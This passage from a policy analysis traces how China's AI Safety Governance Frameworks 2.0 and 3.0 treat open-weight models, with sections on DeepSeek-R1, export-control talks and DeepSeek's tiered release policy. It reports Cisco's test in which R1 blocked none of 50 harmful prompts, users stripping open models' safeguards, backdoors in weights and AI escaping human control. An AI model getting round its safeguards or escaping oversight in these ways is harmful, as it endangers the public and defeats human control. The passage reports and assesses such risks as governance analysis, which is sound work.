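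The best evidence for the 2025 counterpart of clause 5.5 is a single phrase in Geopolitechs, which lists "open-source and supply chain security" among the governance measures of Framework 2.0. The new version therefore still covers the subject, but the emphasis may have changed. The 2024 version treated open source as a way to achieve supply-chain security. The new phrase puts the two side by side, which could mean that the drafters now treat the security of open-source technology as a goal in itself.

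Even that would leave two possibilities, because 安全 can mean "security" or "safety". The drafters could want a secure supply of open-source technology, in which case they kept the 2024 encouragement and perhaps widened it. Or they could want open-source technology to be free of dangerous flaws, which would make the encouragement conditional. The summary is too short to show which they meant. They probably didn't drop the encouragement altogether, since the State Council, China's cabinet, had endorsed open-source AI less than three weeks earlier.

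### What the drafters said

The most direct explanation is in the preface to Framework 2.0. In Jiang's paraphrase, the drafters say that breakthroughs "beyond expectation" drove the update, and they give two examples. One is high-performance reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. The other is the open-sourcing of efficient lightweight models, which made AI systems much easier to deploy.

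This is a reason for revising the whole document, not specifically for adding warnings about open source. The preface, as Jiang reports it, also doesn't explain why easier deployment would increase risk. When deployment takes less money and skill, more organisations run their own models, and some of them will be bad at security. It also becomes cheaper and easier for criminals to run models.

The CAC's announcement is more general, referring in Geopolitechs' translation to rapid advances in AI technologies and applications over the past year and to "new opportunities and challenges". An official from CNCERT-CC, which led the drafting, said the framework balances innovation with governance and deepens consensus on AI safety. The official also hoped it would promote "the inclusive sharing of technological achievements worldwide". That could include open models, but the official didn't mention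 them, and the remark concerns the benefits of sharing rather than its dangers.

The expert explainers are no more specific about open source, and neither mentions open-source models in the quoted passages. Hong Yanqing, the cybersecurity professor, said the new principle on preventing loss of control is meant to guard against threats to human survival. He also said the rules on labelling AI-generated content are a sign that China is aligning itself with international practice. Wang Yingchun's commentary on the CAC's website, as Jiang quotes it, is about human control, social structures and the long-term survival of humanity. This suggests that two well-placed readers considered other changes more important, though it doesn't show that open source was unimportant to the drafters.

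Sheehan and Singer give a more specific explanation: the "rapid proliferation" of open-source models by Chinese developers drove the greater focus on governing them. This is an inference by two outside analysts. It differs a little from the preface because it focuses on Chinese developers, whereas the drafters, in Jiang's account, wrote about models that are easy to deploy, whoever makes them.

### What happened between the two versions

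Changes in what open-weight models could do and how many people used them are more likely to explain the new text than the mere existence of such models. Alibaba had been publishing Qwen models since August 2023, and Meta's Llama models were already popular with Chinese developers when TC260 published Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024.

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, three days after Framework 1.0 was published. o1 was a closed model, but on 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, under a licence that lets almost anyone use and change it. According to ITPro's *The risks of open source AI models*, R1 can compete with leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

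R1 also fits the preface's remark about lightweight models, because DeepSeek published six smaller models as well, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the one with 7 billion needs about 7 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. R1 itself has 671 billion parameters and would need 671 gigabytes, far more than a normal computer has.

DeepSeek made these smaller models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on answers that R1 had generated. They are therefore derivative models, which can inherit flaws from both Alibaba's or Meta's weights and R1's answers. They were a very prominent example of model reuse while the drafters worked on the revision, but nothing in the accounts of the preface shows that the drafters had DeepSeek in mind.

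Concerns about R1's safety appeared just as quickly. Shortly after the model became famous, the American technology company Cisco tested it with 50 harmful prompts chosen at random from HarmBench, a standard set of such prompts. ITPro reports that the model did not block a single one. Fifty is a small sample, but the result is still informative. If R1 had really been able to block 10% of such prompts, the chance of it blocking none out of 50 would have been:

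0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

Cisco's test shows that a very capable Chinese open model had weak safeguards, and this was public more than seven months before Framework 2.0. It doesn't show that Cisco's findings influenced the drafters. The test also measured whether a model would answer or refuse, whereas the countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer quote is about security flaws spreading from one model to another.

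Use of Chinese models grew at home and abroad during these months. Longpre and colleagues found that models from Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than the 15.8% for American developers. Downloads are a rough measure of use, for the reasons given earlier, and many Chinese developers get their models from domestic sites instead. Yuyuan Tantian's figure of more than 10 billion downloads dates from 2026, so it can't show how far the models had spread when the drafters were writing.

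Hospitals are a good example of how quickly a free model can reach sensitive institutions inside China. Zeng and colleagues warned in the medical journal JAMA in April 2025 that at least 300 Chinese hospitals had begun using DeepSeek's models since January, and asked whether this was "too fast, too soon". The count gives little indication of how many patients were exposed to a model's mistakes, because a hospital may use the model for paperwork or for diagnosis, and the risks are very different.

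### State support in July and August 2025

The government kept promoting open source throughout this period. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, supports international open-source communities and the sharing of basic AI resources. The plan also calls for technical safety guidelines for open-source communities and limits the free flow of technology to non-sensitive resources. The government was therefore combining encouragement with caution at least seven weeks before Framework 2.0 came out.

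A month later, the State Council published its opinions on the "AI+" initiative, which CAICT describes as a systematic effort to bring AI into use across the whole of society. One target is for more than 70% of relevant users to have smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027. The opinions also support open-source communities and encourage universities to give students credit for open-source contributions.

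These documents are poor explanations for the warnings in Framework 2.0. The State Council released its opinions on 26 August, 20 days before the framework, when the drafters had probably finished most of their work. Policies that promote open source also gave the drafters no direct reason to write about its dangers.

These policies better explain why the warnings are so mild. A committee under the CAC would have found it awkward to recommend restrictions on releasing weights just after the cabinet had told universities to reward people for open-source work. It could much more easily recommend better assessment, which doesn't stop anyone from publishing a model. Sheehan and Singer likewise conclude that China currently gives development opportunities more weight than risks, in practice as well as in rhetoric. It is an inference that these policies held the drafters back, since none of the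 drafters' quoted statements mentions them.

### Wider use, especially inside China

Wider use of open models is the explanation with the most direct support, because the drafters say something close to it in the preface. It also fits two of the warnings in the 2025 text. The warning about flaws that spread and grow downstream would matter less if only a few laboratories were building on open models, and the warning about criminals assumes that suitable models are easy to get.

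It is harder to say whether the drafters were more worried about use in China or abroad. CNCERT-CC's main job is to protect Chinese networks, so its leading role suggests they were more worried about use in China. The timing of the "AI+" initiative also suggests this, because a government that wants AI in most workplaces has a strong interest in knowing whether hundreds of hospitals use models with the same hidden flaw. The drafters could therefore warn about open models without being hostile to them.

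A political version of this explanation is that the authorities might dislike open models because these models make censorship harder. Sheehan and Singer describe control over politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules. A company can filter its online chatbot's answers, but a person who runs an open model at home can avoid that filter.

This may have played some part, but the reported warnings don't support it very well because they are about security flaws and crime. Sheehan and Singer say the Communist Party fears for its ability to control the information environment, but they don't connect this fear to open source. In the passage on weapons knowledge that Jiang quotes, the drafters attribute the danger to broad training data and retrieval tools, which closed models also have.

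### Diplomacy

Some Chinese commentators present the revision as part of China's diplomacy. Lin connects the framework to global collaboration, and Hong, in a commentary that Jiang cites, presents it as a "China solution" to global AI governance. The CNCERT-CC official spoke of cross-border governance and cooperation through multilateral bodies.

Diplomacy could explain some of the warnings about open source. Foreign critics had called Chinese open models unsafe, and a government that acknowledges a risk looks more responsible than one that denies it. But free models are among the most attractive things China can offer developing countries, and an official statement that such models can spread defects and help criminals makes them harder to promote.

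The framework's diplomatic content is also older than some commentary suggests. Geopolitechs writes that Framework 2.0 "goes further" than its predecessor by calling for global rules through the UN, APEC, G20 and BRICS. TC260 had already named all four in clause 5.10 of the 2024 text, where it also supported a greater voice for developing countries. Unless the drafters greatly expanded this content in 2025, it can't explain much of what changed that year.

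China also had other organisations for AI safety diplomacy. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe the emergence of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they expect to shape discussion of frontier AI risks in China and abroad. Geopolitechs expects a new China-backed international organisation, which it calls WAIO, to take over as the main vehicle for AI safety diplomacy while the CAC concentrates on its domestic system. If this is right, the CAC had little need to use a technical framework for diplomacy. The official English translation shows that the drafters wanted foreign readers, but it is weak evidence that they added the passages on open source for those readers.

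### Preparing standards

Another possibility is that the drafters were preparing for technical standards. TC260 published its draft plan for AI safety standards in January 2025, so it was already turning the first framework into more detailed work when DeepSeek released R1 that month. Naming a risk in the framework gives standards writers a reason to address it. In 2024, a group that wanted to write a standard for testing open-weight models could have cited only the framework's general sentences on model reuse.

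This explanation fits risk grading, which TC260 began to turn into a formal standard ten days after the release. It fits the text on open source less well. If the drafters had mainly wanted to prepare a standard on open models, they would probably have listed the flaws to test for or said who should do the testing. The countermeasure, as Sheehan and Singer describe it, does neither. The plan for standards may have encouraged the drafters to name more risks, but it can't explain why they chose open source, because TC260 could have prepared standards on any of the nearly thirty risks.

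### Did the text on other risks grow as well?

The simplest explanation is that the whole document grew, including the text on open source. SESEC writes that Framework 2.0 adds detail in every section, mainly because it classifies risks more finely and introduces grading principles. SESEC doesn't list open source among the most significant changes.

The next table compares open source with six other subjects. The last column relies on Sheehan and Singer, Jiang, and Geopolitechs, so the 2025 text may contain more on any of these subjects than the column shows.

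| Subject | Framework 1.0 | Accounts of Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source models | Two sentences on model reuse, without the term "open-source" (3.2.1(e)); encouragement in 5.5 | A place in the preface, two warnings, a one-sentence countermeasure and a governance measure |
| Loss of human control | One sentence on the risk (3.2.4(c)); emergency controls in key sectors (4.2.4(b)) | A similar description of the risk, a new principle, an appendix and emergency stops |
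| Weapons knowledge | Part of one risk clause (3.2.2(c)); countermeasures on training data (4.1.2(c)) and on tracing end use (4.2.2(b)) | An account of how training data and retrieval tools could help extremists; a countermeasure on training data |
| Jobs | A phrase about "traditional views on employment" (3.2.4(b)) | A warning of a marked fall in demand for traditional labour |
| Electricity, land and water | Nothing | A warning about the disorderly construction of computing infrastructure |
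| Emotional dependence | Advice on addiction and excessive use by minors (6.4(f)) | A warning that humanlike products can shape users' behaviour |
| Traditional social order | One sentence (3.2.4(b)) | Almost the same sentence |

Open source clearly gained more attention than some subjects, but it wasn't exceptional. Loss of human control gained a principle and an appendix, which are more prominent places than a line in a list of countermeasures. The 2025 version also added a separate warning about the use of electricity, land and water, which the 2024 version didn't mention. Neither change has much to do with open models, so the drafters must have had broader reasons for expanding the document.

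The growth was also uneven. The sentence on AI that escapes human control has 32 words in the official English text of 2024 and 36 in the version that Jiang quotes from 2025. Both mention AI that acquires resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. The main addition is a sudden leap in intelligence. The difference in length means little, because Jiang may have used a different translation or left something out. But the wording is similar enough to show that the drafters kept some of the old risk descriptions and put their effort into other parts of the text.

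The same is true of the passage on social order. Sheehan and Singer call the new discussion of jobs a "marked upgrade" on a brief and ambiguous sentence from 2024. Jiang's quotations show that the 2025 version keeps that sentence almost unchanged and adds the warning about labour.

The 2025 version's overall growth made room for more on open source, but it doesn't explain why the drafters chose to add it. They barely changed the warning about social order, but they added open-source models to an existing warning about inherited flaws and wrote a new warning about criminals. The most likely reason is the spread of capable models that people could run themselves, because it is the only one of these explanations that also appears in the preface.

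## What have the 2025 provisions led to?

The clearest result is Framework 3.0, in which TC260 acknowledges that nobody can update or repair every copy of an open-source model. Framework 2.0's risk-grading scale has also led to work on a national standard, but there is no known standard specifically on open-source models. In 2026, Chinese officials discussed limiting the release of the country's strongest models, but there is no documented connection between those discussions and Framework 2.0.

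### How guidance becomes a rule

TC260's frameworks have no legal force, so they affect companies mainly through other documents. TC260 names a risk, plans standards to address it and invites organisations to draft them. The result can take several forms:

| Form | Must companies follow it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Practice guide | No | Emergency-response guidelines, September 2025 |
| Guidance document (GB/Z) | No | Identity of AI agents, 2026 |
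| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Not by itself, though regulators can rely on it | Basic safety requirements for generative AI services, 2025 |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | Yes | Labels on AI-generated content, 2025 |

The draft standards system of January 2025 was the planning step after Framework 1.0. China's plans for technical standards at that time included frontier risks, meaning dangers from the most capable models, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

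Labelling is the best example of a proposal in the frameworks being followed by binding rules. In clause 5.2 of Framework 1.0, TC260 called for standards and regulations on labelling AI output, covering both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's data. In March 2025, the CAC and three other government bodies issued binding measures on labelling, and a mandatory national standard set out the technical details. Both took effect on 1 September 2025.

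The framework supported a labelling policy the CAC was already pursuing. Chinese rules on synthetic media had required some labels since 2023. The CAC published a draft of the measures on 14 September 2024, five days after Framework 1.0, so officials must have started writing it before the framework came out. The measures got their legal force from the government bodies that issued them. An assessment of open-source models would need similar backing to become a condition of release.

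A framework can also influence companies before any standard exists. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a transcript of a state television interview, the law scholar Wen Yuheng says that Framework 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators can use it to judge companies. A company that ignores its advice therefore takes some risk, even though it breaks no law.

### What followed Framework 2.0

| Development | Date | Status | Connection to Framework 2.0 |
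|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency-response guidelines | 22 September 2025 | Issued as a voluntary practice guide | Came a week later; no documented link |
| Standard on grading AI applications | Call for drafters ten days after Framework 2.0 | Planned; no final version reported | Develops the framework's idea of risk grading |
| General guide to the safe use of AI | January 2026 | Draft for public comment | The preface names no framework |
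| Mandatory standard on AI agent safety | Reported in September 2026 | Drafting had begun | Came later; no documented link |
| Framework 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Published | The preface says it builds on 1.0 and 2.0 |

Apart from Framework 3.0 itself, the grading standard is the development most closely connected to Framework 2.0. It is unclear how far the drafters have got. Framework 3.0 still has its own appendix of grading principles, so the standard has not made them unnecessary. TC260 also kept the same three factors in clause 1.2, so an open-weight model is still difficult to grade at release.

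The emergency-response guidelines explain how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. TC260 probably based them on older plans rather than on Framework 2.0, which came out only about a week earlier, since it had already recommended an emergency response mechanism in 2024. For open-weight models, the guidelines can help each deployer respond only to incidents involving its own copy.

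Many organisations that use AI, as well as companies that build it, helped write TC260's draft guide of January 2026, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则*. They include two large state banks, information centres for health and education, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and CNCERT-CC. This group is well suited to advise on checking downloaded models, because banks and hospitals have to decide whether to trust such models.

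A year after TC260 called for stronger assessment of flaws from open-source models, much of the work apparently remained to be done. The best evidence comes from an official, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre, who says in China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. "Components" may refer to software libraries rather than model weights, but the lack of regular tests for guardrails affects open models either way.

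Rules on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, have moved faster. In May 2026, the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to improve their ability to detect and stop improper behaviour. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Standard, also reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory standard on agent safety. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, says the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

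The contrast suggests that the slow progress on open source partly reflects the government's priorities. China can turn a general warning into a mandatory standard fairly quickly when several ministries want one. Regulators can ask a company that makes agents to improve its product, but a strict standard on open models might require a company not to publish its model, which would conflict with the government's support for open source.

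### What Framework 3.0 keeps and adds

TC260 published Framework 3.0 under the CAC's guidance, as it did the earlier versions, but different organisations had prominent roles. Xinhua names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre among the drafters. OhmyNews counts 26 research institutes, universities and companies in all.

The reasons for the revision also changed. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) discusses agents that carry out tasks, more automated cyberattacks and models that improve themselves. It doesn't mention open-source models, which were one of the two examples in the 2025 preface. Agents had become the main reason for a new version, while open source was by then a familiar part of the risk list.

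The next table compares Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 on the subjects discussed so far. The column on Framework 2.0 relies on Sheehan and Singer. The first three entries for Framework 3.0 cover clauses 2.1 to 2.2.3, which contain the risks inherent in the technology and the first of the application risks. The later application risks may add to these entries.

| Subject | Framework 2.0 | Framework 3.0 | Kept, dropped or added? |
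|---|---|---|---|
| Defect propagation | Flaws in open-source models spread and grow downstream | Backdoors in weights, 2.1.1(c); errors that build up through synthetic data, 2.1.3(g) | Related risks appear; no item on model reuse among the inherent risks |
| Criminal misuse | Open-source models make it easier to train "malicious models" | Users can remove open models' safeguards, 2.1.1(b); AI makes cyberattacks easier, 2.2.3(a) | The concern remains, with more on removing safeguards |
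| Irreversible release | No separate clause reported | Nobody can update or repair all copies of an open model, 2.1.1(b) | Apparently added |
| Safeguards | Stronger assessment of flaws that spread from open-source models | Prohibitions on certain conduct when downloading and using open models, according to 华侨网 | Apparently added |

None of this shows that TC260 dropped a warning from the 2025 framework. In 2024, it classed flaws passed on through model reuse as application risks, so a later clause on those risks would be the natural place to cover them.

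The most important change is in clause 2.1.1(b), on unreliable safety mechanisms. TC260 writes that people may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and that these models can't receive a global update or repair. The 700 unrepaired copies in the earlier example illustrate the second problem. The clause still doesn't say that a developer can't withdraw a model.

The same clause also criticises closed models. Their developers design the safety mechanisms alone, the rules can be opaque and hard for outsiders to check, and users can't adjust the mechanisms to their needs. TC260 therefore presents openness as a trade-off rather than the more dangerous choice. A hospital that needs to inspect and adjust its model might reasonably accept the extra work of installing fixes itself.

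The clause on removing safeguards fits the Financial Times tests better than the 2025 phrase about criminals who "train" models. By contrast, clause 2.2.3(a), on the spread of cyberattack abilities, doesn't distinguish between open and closed models.

Clause 2.1.3(g) covers another way for errors to pass between models. Developers often train models on synthetic data, such as text written by another model. TC260 warns that poor synthetic data can accumulate and amplify errors and existing biases. This could happen with models such as DeepSeek's smaller R1 versions, which were trained on the full R1's answers.

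The new prohibitions are harder to assess. The interviewer in the 华侨网 transcript says Framework 3.0 strengthens the security of the open-source ecosystem and draws "red lines" (红线) for downloading and using open-source models. These would restrict what users do rather than whether developers publish. Because the framework is voluntary, it also gives nobody the power to punish users who ignore the red lines.

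State media also partly answer the question of who should do the assessment. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines companies' own tests, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. This is much more definite than the 2025 sentence that Sheehan and Singer quote. However, he was describing AI testing in general and did not say that a model must pass before its developer can publish the weights.

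### Talks about restricting release

"Tiered governance" (分级管理) means applying stricter rules to more capable or sensitive models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, trace the idea through Chinese legal scholarship and official media. At a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed different rules for three groups of open-source technology:

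- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would file it with regulators.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed, or developers could open it only within strict limits.

Chen's proposal goes well beyond Framework 2.0 because it would determine who may receive the technology, whereas TC260's grading scale helps determine how much care an application needs. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a "negative list" of models whose weights developers may not publish, such as those that could help someone make a biological weapon. Cheung and Wang report both as scholars' proposals, and neither has a documented link to Framework 2.0.

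Since June 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce has led discussions on restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The discussions involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu and covered both open and closed models. Officials had not made any decisions when Gradient Flow wrote the article.

Limits on foreign access would affect open models more than closed ones. A company with an online service can block customers abroad and still serve those at home, but one that puts weights on a public website can't be sure who downloads them or where the files go next. A strict ban on foreign access to a model's weights would therefore also end their public release inside China, even if the ban never mentioned open source.

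In his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping supported both openness and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, quotes Xi's call to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Xi then called on countries to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". TC260 uses the Chinese equivalent of this phrase as a guiding principle in the preface to Framework 3.0. The shared wording links the speech to Framework 3.0, but nothing suggests that the speech came from Framework 2.0.

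Ten days after the speech, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, one of China's strongest models. The Ministry of Commerce's talks were already under way, so officials evidently did not impose a general halt while they considered their options. Around the same time, Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's commentary account, published a version of the tiered approach. It quotes an unnamed policy specialist who proposes opening basic abilities, limiting access to some frontier abilities, and requiring access controls and safety tests for dangerous ones.

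By late October, new export controls on AI had followed. Concordia AI headlined its 29 October analysis "not the end of open weight". This is one research group's judgement, not the wording of the controls, but DeepSeek's public commitment in December to keep releasing open weights supports it. There is no documented link between the export controls and Framework 2.0.

### Are limits coming?

Cheung and Wang think China is converging on tiered governance. They point out that several prominent scholars have argued for it in recent years, and that in 2026 it was raised at a Supreme People's Court roundtable and in a state media account. China also has practical reasons to prefer tiers to a general ban. Open models help Chinese chipmakers improve their products, give foreign developers a reason to use Chinese technology and let Chinese government bodies run models without a foreign supplier.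 Restricting only the most sensitive models would preserve most of these benefits.

Webster believes Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. Similarly, an expert interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says Chinese leaders have put AI safety in general on the agenda but "haven't made up their mind" about it. The expert cites Framework 2.0 as one place where the subject has appeared, and so treats the framework as a sign of growing attention rather than a decision.

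Webster expects restrictions only when officials see security risks that they can't reduce by other means and that outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. He considers political dissent an unlikely trigger, because China already monitors its internet closely. A model capable of serious cyberattacks or a demonstration that AI had helped someone develop a dangerous pathogen could change officials' minds. Even then, they might require better safeguards instead of closing the model.

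Chinese officials may also think they have time. Webster reports a common view in Silicon Valley that the leading open Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones. If a new ability causes a disaster, the first one will probably involve an American model, and Chinese officials could then stop the next open release. Relying on this lag is risky because six months may not be long enough to recognise the danger and agree on a rule, and officials can't recall any Chinese model that is already public by then.

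A senior engineer at Zhipu also told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little because most people lack the computing power to run them on a dangerous scale. That is a fair point about an individual with a laptop, but criminals can rent computers, and developers can use a large model to train smaller ones that need much less power.

The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Cheung and Wang acknowledge that tiered governance has not reached legislation, and Webster expects the government to act if the risks become high enough. The evidence better supports Webster's account of the present, since developers were still releasing strong open models after the talks began. Cheung and Wang are more convincing about what limits would look like, because the main proposals restrict particular abilities and leave most models open.

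A company's decision to keep a model closed is weak evidence for either side. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its online service, which Webster thinks it did for business reasons. It then resumed publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8. If officials had ordered the earlier closure, they would have had to reverse that decision within months.

### DeepSeek's release levels

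The most specific limits so far come from a company. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Cheng Qian (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes it as an internal framework for releases both as open weights and through online services. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* gives the conditions for publishing weights:

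| Level | The model's abilities | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against red lines, strict safeguards, explicit approval and tests without guardrails; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Analysis against red lines, and a documented safety margin |

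The tests without guardrails are a good response to the problem in clause 2.1.1(b) of Framework 3.0, because if users can remove a model's refusals, a developer needs to know what the model can do without them. DeepSeek also says it won't release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The test results can therefore affect whether a model is released, which Framework 1.0 did not require.

DeepSeek's policy has no documented link to Framework 2.0, and its list of risks suggests a different influence. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which also covers large models, names nearly the same four risks, while TC260's list is much broader and includes jobs and energy use. A company with users in Europe has reasons to follow the EU list, but this doesn't show that DeepSeek copied it.

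The main weakness is that the boundary between L1 and L2 moves when a stronger open-weight model is released. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability, the global frontier is 80, and a new DeepSeek model scores 70. That model is at L2 and needs the extra tests. If another company then publishes an open model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model falls to L1 and no longer needs them, although its abilities have not changed.

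DeepSeek could defend this by arguing that the marginal risk is small, but the earlier objection about a series of releases also applies here. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would avoid this problem, though someone would have to decide where to set it.

DeepSeek also supervises its own policy through an ethics committee with at least seven members from its management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It commissioned an outside assessment of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, from Concordia AI, which published its report on 25 November. For a model at L3, however, DeepSeek only has to record the safety margin internally, so outsiders may have no way to check it before the weights are public.
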